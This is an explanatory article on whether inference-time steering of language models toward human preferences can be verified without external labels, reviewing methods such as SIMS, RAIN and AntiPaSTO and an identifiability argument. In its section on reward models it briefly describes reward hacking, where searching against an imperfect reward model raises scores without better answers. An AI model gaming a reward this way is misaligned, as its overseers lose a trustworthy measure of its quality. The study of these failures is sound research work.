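# Verifying inference-time steering toward human preferences without external labels

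## What steering at inference time is and what verifying it means

Inference-time steering means changing what a language model writes while it is running, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A developer who wants a chatbot to answer more briefly, or to flatter its users less, can retrain it, but steering needs fewer resources. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) reports that its whole procedure takes about 100 seconds, compared with hours or days for reinforcement learning. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the result takes up less than 10 kilobytes.

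Most steering methods start from examples that people have labeled as good or bad. Labeling is slow and expensive, so some newer methods have the model write several answers and rank them, then use the ranking to determine the direction of steering. Since no person has compared the answers, it is an open question whether people would prefer the steered ones, and a harder one whether anyone could find out without asking them.

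### How steering works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Steering usually acts on the residual stream, which is the running total of the layers' contributions for a given token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts that researchers have matched to directions in the space of activations. Pushing the activations along one of these directions tends to change the text accordingly.

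A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the activations for this purpose. The common recipe starts from $N$ pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair share a prompt, but one shows the wanted behaviour and the other does not. One runs the model on both, records the activations $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ at a chosen layer, and averages the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

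While the model answers a new prompt, each activation $h$ at that layer becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives this definition and adds that a positive $\alpha$ steers toward the behaviour and a negative one away from it.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Its pairs were multiple-choice questions that differed only in the answer letter at the end, and it added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, while subtracting it lowered the probability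 to 0.45.

The recipe doesn't specify the layer or the strength, so researchers have to find both by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer on held-out questions. They also limited the multiplier, because GPT-4 and human readers both judged the text to be worse at large values. Steering can also move a score in the wrong direction. Their sycophancy vector was meant to make the same 13B model agree more with its users, but adding it lowered the model's score on the multiple-choice test from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.56. The effect of a given $\alpha$ also depends on the size of the activations, which varies across layers and models, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports the size of the push relative to the usual size of the residual stream.

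Another approach leaves the activations unchanged and intervenes in decoding, the step at which the model picks its next token from a list of probabilities. A score for how well the text is going shifts the choice at each step. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) found that intervening at a subset of the tokens is often enough, and that too much intervention can do harm.

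Another approach is to let the model write freely and search among the results. The simplest version is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Other versions explore several continuations of each partial answer, which *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) notes requires a lot of computation. Approaches can also be combined. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), by Ashrafi, Unanue and Piccardi, uses a separate scoring function, trained on preference data, to guide edits to the model's activations.

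Steering activations requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from models with public weights, most of them small. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 methods, including prompting, which changes the input and so is not steering in the sense used above. Only about half of the methods had been tested on a model with 12 billion parameters or more. The paper's own experiments cover models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It is unclear how far such results carry over to the largest commercial systems.

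### Preference comparisons, reward models and judges

Guided decoding and search both need a score, and the usual source is a preference comparison. A person sees a prompt with two answers and says which is better. A reward model is a model trained on many such comparisons to give any single answer a number. The standard link between the numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry assumption:

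$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. The assumption is strong. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, they must prefer A to C with probability about 0.78, though real people's preferences need not follow this rule.

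A reward model also has errors, so a search for the highest score tends to pick answers whose scores are too high. The score then rises without the answers improving, which is called reward hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking even when success is measured by comparisons rather than average reward.

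A judge is a model that scores outputs, or chooses between them, in place of a person. It is often a large general-purpose model with written instructions, and what it measures depends on those instructions. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the target behaviour an answer displayed, on a scale from 1 to 10. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, instructs its judge to check only whether a given concept appears in the text, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". Either judge could therefore give a high score to an answer nobody would want.

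An external label is a judgement of an output that comes from outside the model being steered. Such labels come mainly from people, but GPT-4's judgement of a Llama model's output is also external. Scores that the steered model gives its own outputs are self-assessment.

### The quantity to estimate

The claim that people prefer the steered model becomes testable once someone says which people, which prompts and compared with what. Write $x$ for a prompt drawn from a stated set, $y_0$ for the unsteered model's answer and $y_s$ for the steered one. The quantity at stake is

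$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_0,\,y_s}\left[\,P(\text{a person drawn from the stated population prefers } y_s \text{ to } y_0 \mid x)\,\right]$$

This is the win rate of the steered model against the unsteered one. At 0.5, people on average favour neither.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that only a win rate, up to an order-preserving rescaling, meets two requirements for an evaluation. First, for a single prompt and pair of answers, the score should rise with the probability that one answer is preferred over the other. Second, the evaluation should weight each case by how often the prompt occurs and how often the models write those answers. Accuracy at ranking a stored collection of answers fails the second requirement, because the steered model might hardly ever write those answers.

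In this set-up, the experimenter chooses the prompts and the two models, but can affect the pattern of preference only by choosing where to collect the judgements. A win rate from paid annotators therefore describes the preferences of paid annotators under the instructions they had. The win rate is also an average, so if half the population nearly always wants the short answer and the other half nearly never does, $W$ is close to 0.5 and describes neither half. A high win rate against some third model is not $W$, because the ranking of models can depend on the opponent.

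Preference verification means estimating $W$ with a known margin of error. An estimate of 0.55 ± 0.10 is too imprecise to show whether people prefer the steered answers. The margin must also include errors that don't come from sampling, such as the difference between a judge's preferences and people's when a judge supplies the comparisons. Using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge prefers the steered answer, but it doesn't reduce that difference.

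### Shorter answers, and whether anyone wants them

Effect verification shows only that steering changed a specified behaviour, whether or not anyone likes the change. Output length is a good example because a computer can count words.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a vector for conciseness in Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, from the difference between prompts with and without a request to be brief. When they asked for a film plot involving a dream, fist fighting and a superpower, the answer was 324 words long without steering, 228 at strength 5, 203 at strength 10, 81 at strength 20, and a single sentence of 23 words at strength 40. Stronger steering also gave shorter answers on a set of 50 prompts. Counting words was enough to show that the vector works, so nobody had to judge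 the quality of the answers.

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) measures the length of a model's written reasoning by its median number of tokens, excluding runs that broke down. Steering toward wordiness can cause more breakdowns, and the broken runs can be unusually long, so excluding them may distort the measured effect. The study therefore reports the failure rate alongside the length. For behaviours without a natural unit, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also measures effect, using a slope that shows how fast the model's leaning toward the target answer grows as the steering strength increases.

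Word counts don't show whether a reader would prefer the 23-word answer or the 324-word one, and existing research on length and preference does not settle it either. In the preference data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were on average slightly longer than rejected ones. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs built to differ in quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and annotators picked the better one in 66.9%. A follow-up with 300 judgements from 12 returning annotators reversed which output was longer, but it still could not separate a preference for length from a preference for substance, because rewriting a text to a word count may also change its quality. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human comparisons, annotators were instructed to rate length against what the prompt calls for. A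 bare "yes" is a succinct reply to a yes-or-no question, and two replies of equal length can count as succinct for one prompt and verbose for another. The same steering vector could therefore plausibly produce the preferred answers on one set of prompts and the rejected ones on another.

A separate check is whether steering has side effects on things it was supposed to leave alone, such as general knowledge or safe behaviour. Cui and Chen tested their steered models on MMLU, a broad exam of 57 subjects, and found little change for most vectors but substantial drops for those aimed at sycophancy and truthfulness. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures such side effects across nine areas of safety. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each prompt should contain, then mark the model's answers against them. This comes closer to measuring preference,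 but GPT-4o marks for comprehensiveness and relevance without seeing the instruction about form or length, so a short answer may lose marks for omitting details the reader didn't want. A steered model can pass all these checks even if most readers prefer the original model.

### Four readings of "no external labels"

Authors use "without external labels", and similar terms such as "unsupervised" and "human-independent", to mean quite different things. The four readings below run from weakest to strongest, and each includes the ones above it.

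1. *Label-free fitting.* No external label goes into finding the steering direction or the score that guides the search.
2. *Label-free tuning.* In addition, no external label helps to choose the strength, the sign or the layer.
3. *Label-free evaluation.* In addition, no external label enters the test of whether the steering succeeded.
4. *Label-free throughout.* In addition, no component anywhere learned from human judgements in the first place, neither the steered model nor any reward model or judge.

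"Training-free" is not on the list because it only means the weights do not change. The training-free methods that *IDEEA* (2026) describes start from a labelled set of conversations. Cui and Chen call their method human-independent because it needs no handwritten prompts. However, it runs on any labelled dataset, takes the right answers from the answer key, and picks the layer and the strength by accuracy on further labelled questions. Even its fitting is therefore not label-free by the definitions above.

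Fitting a vector without labels is easy enough for some behaviours. To build a vector for shorter reasoning, *Steer2Edit* (2026) sorts the model's own reasoning by length and contrasts the shortest 5% with the longest 5%. For truthfulness, it needs an outside judge, QwQ-32B, to decide which answers are true. Labels often come back unnoticed during tuning. Researchers may find a direction without labels and then try a dozen strengths on a validation set with human answers, or, as Panickssery and colleagues did, stop raising the multiplier when readers find that the text gets worse.

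Verifying that people prefer a steered model's outputs is hardest when the evaluation itself uses no labels. If a few hundred people compare the outputs, verification is straightforward, even if the method needed no labels for fitting or tuning. Many evaluations replace those people with a judge model. *Self-Improving Model Steering* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents its method, SIMS, as working without external supervision, but SIMS mostly takes its preferences from a separate ranking model, and GPT-4o judges the outcome. Such a judge can add its own bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 tends to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality, so the judge might mark down a conciseness vector's outputs when people would have had no preference.

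Almost no method in the literature is label-free at every stage. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, steered Llama 2 Chat, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward model built on human comparisons. When a chat model like this ranks its own answers, nobody supplies a new label, but the ranking may draw on many earlier labels that other people gave to other outputs. An evaluation without new labels can therefore still have some connection to human preference, though how informative that connection is depends on whether the earlier judgements still hold for steered answers. A method would be label-free at every stage if it took a model that never learned from human judgements, steered it with a vector built from its own longest and shortest outputs, and tested the result with a word count. The word count would verify that steering had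 an effect, but it would have no connection to human preference.

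## How label-free steering methods work and where human judgement enters

Steering methods that use no labels still need a source for their direction. SIMS (Zhu and colleagues) derives it from a ranking of several answers to the same prompt. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has the model evaluate its own unfinished answer and backtrack if the evaluation is poor. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) starts from two words with opposite meanings. These researchers all claim some independence from human labels for their methods, and each claim is partly true. How far it holds depends on where the ranking, the sign and the final score come from.

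### SIMS: a direction from ranked answers

SIMS needs a supply of prompts but no reference answers. One round works as follows:

1. The model, with whatever steering it has so far, writes $K$ answers to each of $N$ prompts.
2. A ranker, which the paper calls a preference oracle, compares the answers to each prompt.
3. Answers that do well against the current model's output go into a preferred set, and answers that do badly go into a rejected set.
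4. The original model reads each prompt together with its answer, while the program records the activations at every layer.
5. A fitting procedure finds functions that move activations away from the rejected group and toward the preferred group.
6. The model runs with these functions in place, and the next round begins.

Zhu and colleagues use an existing procedure, Householder pseudo-rotation, rather than adding a fixed vector. It finds planes that separate the two groups, then reflects and rotates activations toward the preferred side. They state that the rounds steadily improve the expected preference reward "under mild assumptions about oracle accuracy". If the aim is to please people, the ranker is accurate only if it agrees with people, and someone would need to verify that agreement.

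By default, a separate model ranks the answers. In a variant called prompt ranking, the backbone model (the one being steered) ranks them instead. As the algorithm is written, the backbone generates the answers with steering applied and ranks them without it. The ranking prompt asks the model to list "which responses would be preferred by humans", as if for a leaderboard. The top answer becomes the preferred example and the bottom one the rejected example.

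Another variant, contrast sampling, keeps a bank of prompts and answers from all earlier rounds and fits the steering to the most informative ones. It scores each prompt by

$$r = \max_k P(y_k \succ \pi) - \max_k P(y_k \prec \pi)$$

where $P(y_k \succ \pi)$ is the ranker's probability that answer $y_k$ beats the current model's output. The stated aim is to pick the most contrasting pairs, but the printed formula doesn't measure contrast. If ties are impossible, $r$ equals the best answer's win probability plus the worst answer's, minus one. A prompt whose best and worst answers have win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 then scores 0.7, while a prompt with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0. The authors' code may compute a difference instead. In either case the probabilities come from the separate ranker, so contrast sampling depends on it as much as the default version does.

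### What the ranker learned from

The separate ranker in the experiments is PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that compares two answers to the same prompt. The model card, LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, lists six training sets. They are OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, its WebGPT comparisons of answers researched on the web, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue, Chatbot Arena conversations in which visitors to the website voted between two models' answers, a synthetic set, and UltraFeedback, which is also the source of the prompts for SIMS.

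PairRM's rankings rest largely on earlier human judgements, because people made many of the comparisons it was trained on. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists human annotators for WebGPT, OpenAI's summaries and the helpful part of Anthropic's data, and its counts for these sets total about 230,000 pairs. PairRM's developers also describe its training data as human in their package notes, *llm-blender 0.0.2* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2024).

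GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and Zhu and colleagues are mistaken when they write that human annotators ranked them. To build the dataset, Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then gave every answer marks from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written standards for each mark. Their table of datasets lists UltraFeedback's annotator as "AI". *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the data in the same way, and its experiments used PairRM to relabel the GPT-4 pairs to avoid mixing two annotators.

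In their main comparison, Zhu and colleagues test SIMS against conventional steering fitted to UltraFeedback's rankings, which GPT-4 produced. They conclude that SIMS does better than methods that need annotated data, but the experiment compares steering toward PairRM's preferences with steering toward GPT-4's, as judged by GPT-4o. It provides no evidence about how SIMS would compare with steering fitted to fresh human rankings.

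The SIMS experiments kept only the prompts from UltraFeedback and discarded its answers and rankings. However, PairRM's training sets included UltraFeedback, so it may already have learned from GPT-4's scores on answers to those same prompts, and discarding the rankings would not remove that influence.

GPT-4's scores only partly predict human preference. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four sets of human comparisons. On average, it picked the answer people had preferred in 66.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding other preference datasets, including human comparisons, raised the average to 71.0%. No model could reach 100% because annotators disagree, but steering by a ranking based on GPT-4's scores could still often favour answers that people don't want.

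### What the SIMS scores measure

The evaluation uses AlpacaEval, in which a judge model, here GPT-4o, compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, here GPT-4 Turbo. The plain win rate is GPT-4o's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the second measure, the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

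For Llama-3 8B, SIMS raised the length-controlled win rate from 2.86% to 11.89% after one round and 20.06% after three. The plain win rate rose from 3.35% to 4.00% after one round and 5.93% after three (5.79% elsewhere in the paper), so GPT-4o still picked GPT-4 Turbo's answer about 94% of the time.

*RainbowPO* (2024) explains how the adjustment works. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

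$$P(\text{judge prefers the model's answer to } x) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta_x + c_x)$$

Here $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, $a$ is the model's quality, $b$ is the effect of length, and $c_x$ is the effect of the prompt on the outcome. The length-controlled rate is the average prediction with $\Delta_x$ set to zero for every prompt. If the model's answers are much shorter than the reference answers and the fitted $b$ is large, the adjustment can greatly raise the score.

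Nearly all of the SIMS experiments limited answers to 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, and several sample answers in the paper stop mid-list. A judge has good reason to prefer a full answer from GPT-4 Turbo to a truncated one, so a low unadjusted win rate is unsurprising. The adjustment attributes some of those losses to length and removes them.

The limit can't be the whole explanation, because the unsteered model had the same limit and its length-controlled win rate is slightly below its plain rate. If the reported percentages are converted to odds, the plain odds of winning rose by a factor of about 1.2 in the first round of SIMS, while the length-controlled odds rose by a factor of about 4.6. By this rough measure, most of the length-controlled gain in that round comes from a change in the length adjustment, and little of it from GPT-4o choosing the steered answers more often.

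That change could have at least two causes. Steering might have made the answers shorter, which would increase the correction. Or the steered answers might have started to win mainly where GPT-4 Turbo's answer was also short, which would make the regression assign a larger effect to length. In the second case, the steered answers could really be better, with the 128-token limit hiding the improvement. The paper reports no average answer lengths, so its figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Because the limit applied to only one side, there were probably also few comparisons at equal length, so the adjusted score relies on extrapolation.

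Raising the limit brings the two measures back together:

| Llama-3 8B | Length-controlled, 128 tokens | Plain, 128 tokens | Length-controlled, 2,048 tokens | Plain, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.86 | 3.35 | 20.63 | 21.80 |
| Steered with UltraFeedback's rankings | 18.36 | 5.12 | 22.86 | 22.05 |
| SIMS | 20.06 | 5.93 | 26.35 | 23.69 |

When the model can finish its answers, SIMS adds 5.7 percentage points to the length-controlled win rate and 1.9 to the plain win rate. These figures reflect ordinary use better than the sevenfold increase at 128 tokens. Letting the unsteered model write longer answers raised its plain win rate far more than any of the steering did.

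The length-controlled rate has some support as a measure for ordinary answers. *RainbowPO* reports that the adjustment raises the rank correlation between the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena leaderboards from 0.93 to 0.98. That evidence concerns ranking many models on complete answers, and it may not apply to truncated ones. The adjustment also does not entirely remove the effect of length. When *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the length requested from a version of Llama-3 8B Instruct trained to follow length instructions, the length-controlled rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

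The paper's other results also show improvement but have similar limits. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. SIMS scored 15.3 after one round and 25.1 after two, and contrast sampling reached 33.4 after three. On a 1-billion-parameter model, all versions of SIMS did very badly, with a length-controlled rate of 0.92%, because the model mostly wrote short, repetitive text that gave the ranker little to distinguish. Steering fitted to randomly assigned labels raised the length-controlled rate on the 8B model to 6.03%, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on a meaningful ranking.

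The strongest support for label-free fitting comes from prompt ranking, which uses the 8B model's own rankings instead of PairRM's. Its best result was 20.42% length-controlled and 5.59% plain, very close to the default version. At 2,048 tokens, prompt ranking did slightly better than the default, at 26.91% and 24.42%. It was much weaker with only two answers to choose between, with a length-controlled rate of 6.83% compared with 14.21% for the default. With enough answers to rank, the model's own judgement appears to be about as useful as PairRM's for fitting, based on GPT-4o's evaluations.

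### RAIN: judging a partial answer and rewinding

RAIN searches over possible answers and leaves the activations alone. Its basic unit is a short run of tokens. The model proposes several continuations of the text so far, and the program arranges them in a tree. It explores the tree by repeatedly choosing the continuation with the highest value of

$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum n}}{1 + n}$$

where $v$ is the average score of texts that begin with that continuation, $p$ is the model's own probability for it, $n$ is how often the search has visited it, and the sum covers all its alternatives. The first term favours continuations that have scored well, and the other favours likely ones that the search has hardly tried.

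When the search reaches the end of a branch, the model judges the partial answer by choosing between two options, harmless (+1) and harmful (−1). Models sometimes favour option A or option B regardless of its content, so RAIN asks again with the options swapped and averages the scores. RAIN then updates the scores along the branch, adds new continuations at its end and rewinds to the starting point for another pass. It also adjusts the scores of similar continuations, using a separate model called Sentence-BERT to measure similarity. Once the most visited continuation scores well enough, or the search runs out of passes, RAIN adds that continuation to the answer and proceeds from there.

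Li and colleagues say that RAIN relies on no human annotations and no labelled or unlabelled data, and that the self-evaluation prompt tells the model which human goals and preferences to apply. Both statements are accurate. No person judges any answer during the search, but a person decided that harmlessness was the goal and wrote it into the prompt. Replacing "harmless" with another word would make the same search favour different answers. The search also cannot show whether users care more about harmlessness than about getting a useful reply.

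RAIN raised the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that GPT-4 judged harmless from 82% to 97%, while keeping helpfulness about the same. On small models, helpfulness fell slightly. Larger models judged themselves much more accurately: self-evaluations agreed with GPT-4 52% of the time for LLaMA 7B, 81% for LLaMA 30B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B.

The 7B result is odd because the harmlessness rate rose from 64.4% to 69.3% even though the model's verdicts were only 52% accurate, barely better than chance. The paper's explanation is that any advantage over chance can help the search. The search may also make answers safer for reasons unrelated to the verdicts, which a run with random verdicts could test. Generating 500 answers and having the same 7B model pick the best one brought no improvement.

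In RAIN's evaluation, ten people judged answers from LLaMA-2 13B and found 96.6% of the RAIN answers harmless, compared with 89.5% of the ordinary ones. GPT-4 was slightly more lenient, at 98.3% and 91.1%, but found almost the same difference of about seven points. This is good evidence that RAIN had its intended effect on that model. It doesn't show that people preferred the RAIN answers overall, because the reported measure is harmlessness, and an answer that says almost nothing can be harmless.

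By 2026 RAIN was mostly of historical interest. Si and colleagues included it in their survey, but they left all methods that repeatedly rewrite an answer, as RAIN does, out of their new experiments because such methods took too long to run. Li and colleagues had reported that RAIN took about four times the normal running time on models with 30 to 70 billion parameters.

### AntiPaSTO: two words and an unknown sign

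AntiPaSTO puts two contrasting words into the same template to make pairs of prompts such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", each followed by the same question. It records the model's activations at the last token, before the model replies, so training doesn't require the model to write or judge any answers. If the two versions would lead to different replies, the information that separates them should already be in those activations. Clark used 800 such pairs and estimates that about 95% of the activation is common to both versions.

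Averaging the differences would give an ordinary steering vector. Clark instead trains an adapter, a small addition to the model that rotates and rescales the main components of some weight matrices. Setting a number $\alpha$ to +1 or −1 steers the model in opposite directions, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. The stored weights don't change, but the layers effectively compute with altered ones, so AntiPaSTO is a borderline case of inference-time steering as defined above.

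The training loss compares activations at the different settings. Let $d$ be the difference between the honest and dishonest versions in the original model, and let $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ be the changes in that difference at $\alpha = +1$ and $\alpha = -1$. The central quantity is

$$a = \cos(\delta_+, d)\cdot\cos(\delta_-, d)\cdot(\text{share of the change inside a chosen subspace})$$

Training makes $a$ as negative as possible, which requires the two changes to point in opposite directions along $d$. To keep the text coherent, a constraint limits how much probability steering may shift between next tokens, allowing larger shifts where the model was already uncertain. Another constraint requires the model's leaning toward one of the two responses to rise at one setting and fall at the other.

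Swapping $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ leaves the loss unchanged, and the constraint on the model's leaning accepts either order. So training can produce an adapter for which +1 means more honest or less honest, depending on the random seed. The direction $d$ has a known honest end, but $\delta$ only measures whether the gap between the two versions widens or narrows. If steering shifts both versions equally, the shift cancels out, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

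After training, Clark adds a calibration step that uses a small validation set to determine which setting makes the model more honest and which makes it more dishonest. Data without labels can't supply this information in general, so the set has to contain cases where the honest side is already known. The labels are needed to answer only this one yes-or-no question for each trained adapter.

Clark argues that the method needs exactly two human choices, the words "honest" and "dishonest", and compares this to labelling the centres of two clusters instead of every example. That is a fair description of training, but the count is too low once calibration is included.

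The evaluation used DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 moral dilemmas with annotations showing whether a value such as honesty supports or opposes the proposed action. The main score, Steering F1, rewards answers that flip in the intended direction and penalises flips in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a prompt written by GPT-4o mini and 4.5 for a simple prompt.

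In the raw figures, AntiPaSTO changed the answer on 29.9% of the honesty questions, and only 1.9% of them flipped the wrong way. But it also changed the answer on 47.0% of the control questions, compared with 13.4% for simple prompting. These questions cover topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, and their answers should not have changed. AntiPaSTO's advantage was smaller on larger models with default settings, with a score of 5.5 on Gemma-3-4B. Further experimentation gave 43.9 on Gemma-3-12B, while the best score on Llama-3.1-8B was 9.4.

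Even a clean result on this test would verify only the effect of steering. In 145 of the dilemmas, honesty conflicts with another value, such as loyalty, patience or self-interest. A model steered toward honesty would tell the truth in more of them, but people might not prefer that, since many think some white lies are fine.

### The four readings applied

Neither contrast sampling nor the default version of SIMS is fitted without labels, because both use PairRM's rankings, which are external labels. SIMS with prompt ranking, RAIN and the training stage of AntiPaSTO are label-free, but a person still specifies what is wanted, through a request to predict human preferences, a definition of harm or a pair of words. Such a specification is not a label because it doesn't say which of two actual outputs is better. Unlike a label, it can also go wrong if the model interprets "harmless" differently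 from the user.

AntiPaSTO does not meet the standard of label-free tuning because of its calibration step. SIMS with prompt ranking takes its sign from the model's own ranking, but Zhu and colleagues base their advice to stop after three rounds on AlpacaEval scores from GPT-4o. Anyone who follows that advice relies on external labels to decide how far to steer. RAIN used the same two search constants in every experiment. If nobody chose them by looking at GPT-4's verdicts, RAIN also meets the standard.

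None of the methods has a label-free evaluation, so none is label-free throughout. SIMS is evaluated mainly with GPT-4o, and its paper adds eight standard benchmarks, on which the average score rose by about 2.3 points. Most of these benchmarks have answer keys, so the rise is better evidence of correct answers than of preferred ones. RAIN comes closest to being label-free when it runs on the original LLaMA models, which were not trained on human preferences. The remaining human input is then the text the model learned from, the wording of the prompt and the final evaluation.

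When a method trained without labels is tested with them, the evidence that the steering worked comes from the test's labels, so the method's success doesn't show that verification needs none. The method itself still doesn't depend on labels, which may be all that matters to someone who wants to avoid the cost of labelling. The tests above also don't measure what matters here, which is whether people prefer steered answers to unsteered ones overall. AlpacaEval compares the steered model with GPT-4 Turbo instead of the unsteered model, and none of the reported human results measures this overall preference.

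Descriptions such as "training-free" can hide even more outside judgement. *SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2026) steers decoding by computing next-token probabilities with and without a written instruction and amplifying the difference. GPT-4.1 scores a first draft of each answer from 0 to 100, and a low score leads to stronger steering. GPT-4.1 also judges the final answers. An external label therefore affects every response, and any quirk in GPT-4.1's judgements can influence both the steering and the final evaluation. Across eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, GPT-4.1 rated the steered answers as more helpful, with a win rate that exceeded the loss rate by an average of 64.4 percentage points. It is unknown how much of that margin would remain if people judged the answers.

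| Method | Source of the ranking | Source of the sign | Source of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS, default and contrast sampling | PairRM, which learned from human comparisons and GPT-4's scores | The same ranking | GPT-4o; answer keys on some benchmarks |
| SIMS, prompt ranking | The unsteered backbone model, asked what people would prefer | The same ranking | GPT-4o; answer keys on some benchmarks |
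| RAIN | The model's verdicts on its own partial answers | The goal written into the self-evaluation prompt | GPT-4 for harmlessness, with a check by ten people on one model |
| AntiPaSTO | None; training uses two contrasting words | A small validation set | Value annotations in DailyDilemmas |
| SDA | None; GPT-4.1 scores a draft to set the strength | A written instruction | GPT-4.1 |

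## Why unlabelled data cannot settle what people prefer

All five methods in the table above get their final score from outside judgements. A method that starts with no information about what people like would need such judgements however clever it was and however much unlabelled data it had. The argument for this is based on identifiability, which means whether any amount of the available data could single out the true answer. One serious objection is that language models learn from text that people wrote, and people often write about what they like.

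### Two worlds with the same data

The argument has three premises:

1. The win rate $W$ depends on which answers people would choose.
2. The verification method uses only the prompts, the steered and unsteered answers, and whatever the model computes from them, such as activations and scores. Call all of this $D$.
3. Two worlds are possible that have the same $D$ but different win rates.

Suppose a developer has steered a model toward shorter answers. In world A, people prefer the steered answer 70% of the time. World B contains the same prompts, answers and scores, but people there prefer the steered answer only 30% of the time. The method computes its estimate $w$ from $D$ alone, so it returns the same number in both worlds. Whatever that number is,

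$$|w - 0.7| + |w - 0.3| \ge 0.4$$

so the estimate is wrong by at least 20 percentage points in one of the worlds. The safest answer is 0.5, which is wrong by exactly 20 points in both and doesn't help the developer decide whether to use the steered model.

Randomizing the method's answer does not help. If the method outputs "people prefer the steered answers" with probability $q$ and the opposite otherwise, it is right with probability $q$ in world A and $1-q$ in world B, so it can't beat a coin flip in both. Adding a margin of error does not help either, because an interval that contains the true win rate in both worlds must stretch at least from 0.3 to 0.7. If the win rate could be anything from 0 to 1, the only interval guaranteed to contain it is that whole range.

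Collecting more prompts and answers makes $D$ larger, but the larger $D$ is still the same in both worlds. Bayes' rule gives the odds of world A over world B after someone has seen the data:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The data are equally likely in both worlds, so the first factor on the right equals 1 and the odds do not change. Anyone who concludes that world A is more likely must have had a reason to think so before looking at $D$.

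The third premise can hold within a single world, between two groups of users. Stolfo and colleagues used steering to cut a film plot to a single sentence. Someone browsing on a phone might welcome the short version, but a student who needs the whole plot probably would not. The prompts, answers and scores are the same for both readers. A method can give each group its own estimate only if someone specifies which group is reading, and even then the estimate has to come from what the model already learned about such readers.

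### Behaviour and preference

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result for an observer with better data. The observer watches a person act and tries to work out what they want. A reward function $R$ represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation. A planner $p$ describes how the person turns those wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. The person's behaviour is then $\pi = p(R)$. The observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so watching for longer gives them no new information.

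Any reward function $R$ fits any behaviour $\pi$, because some planner ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$ anyway. Favouring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find absurd explanations among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever they wanted. In another, the person always does the opposite of what they want.

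A sensible explanation also has a mirror image. Define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a person with the opposite wants and the opposite planner behaves identically. The mirror image takes only a slightly longer program, so simplicity can't rule it out. Someone who likes short answers and picks them behaves exactly like someone who dislikes short answers and always picks what they dislike.

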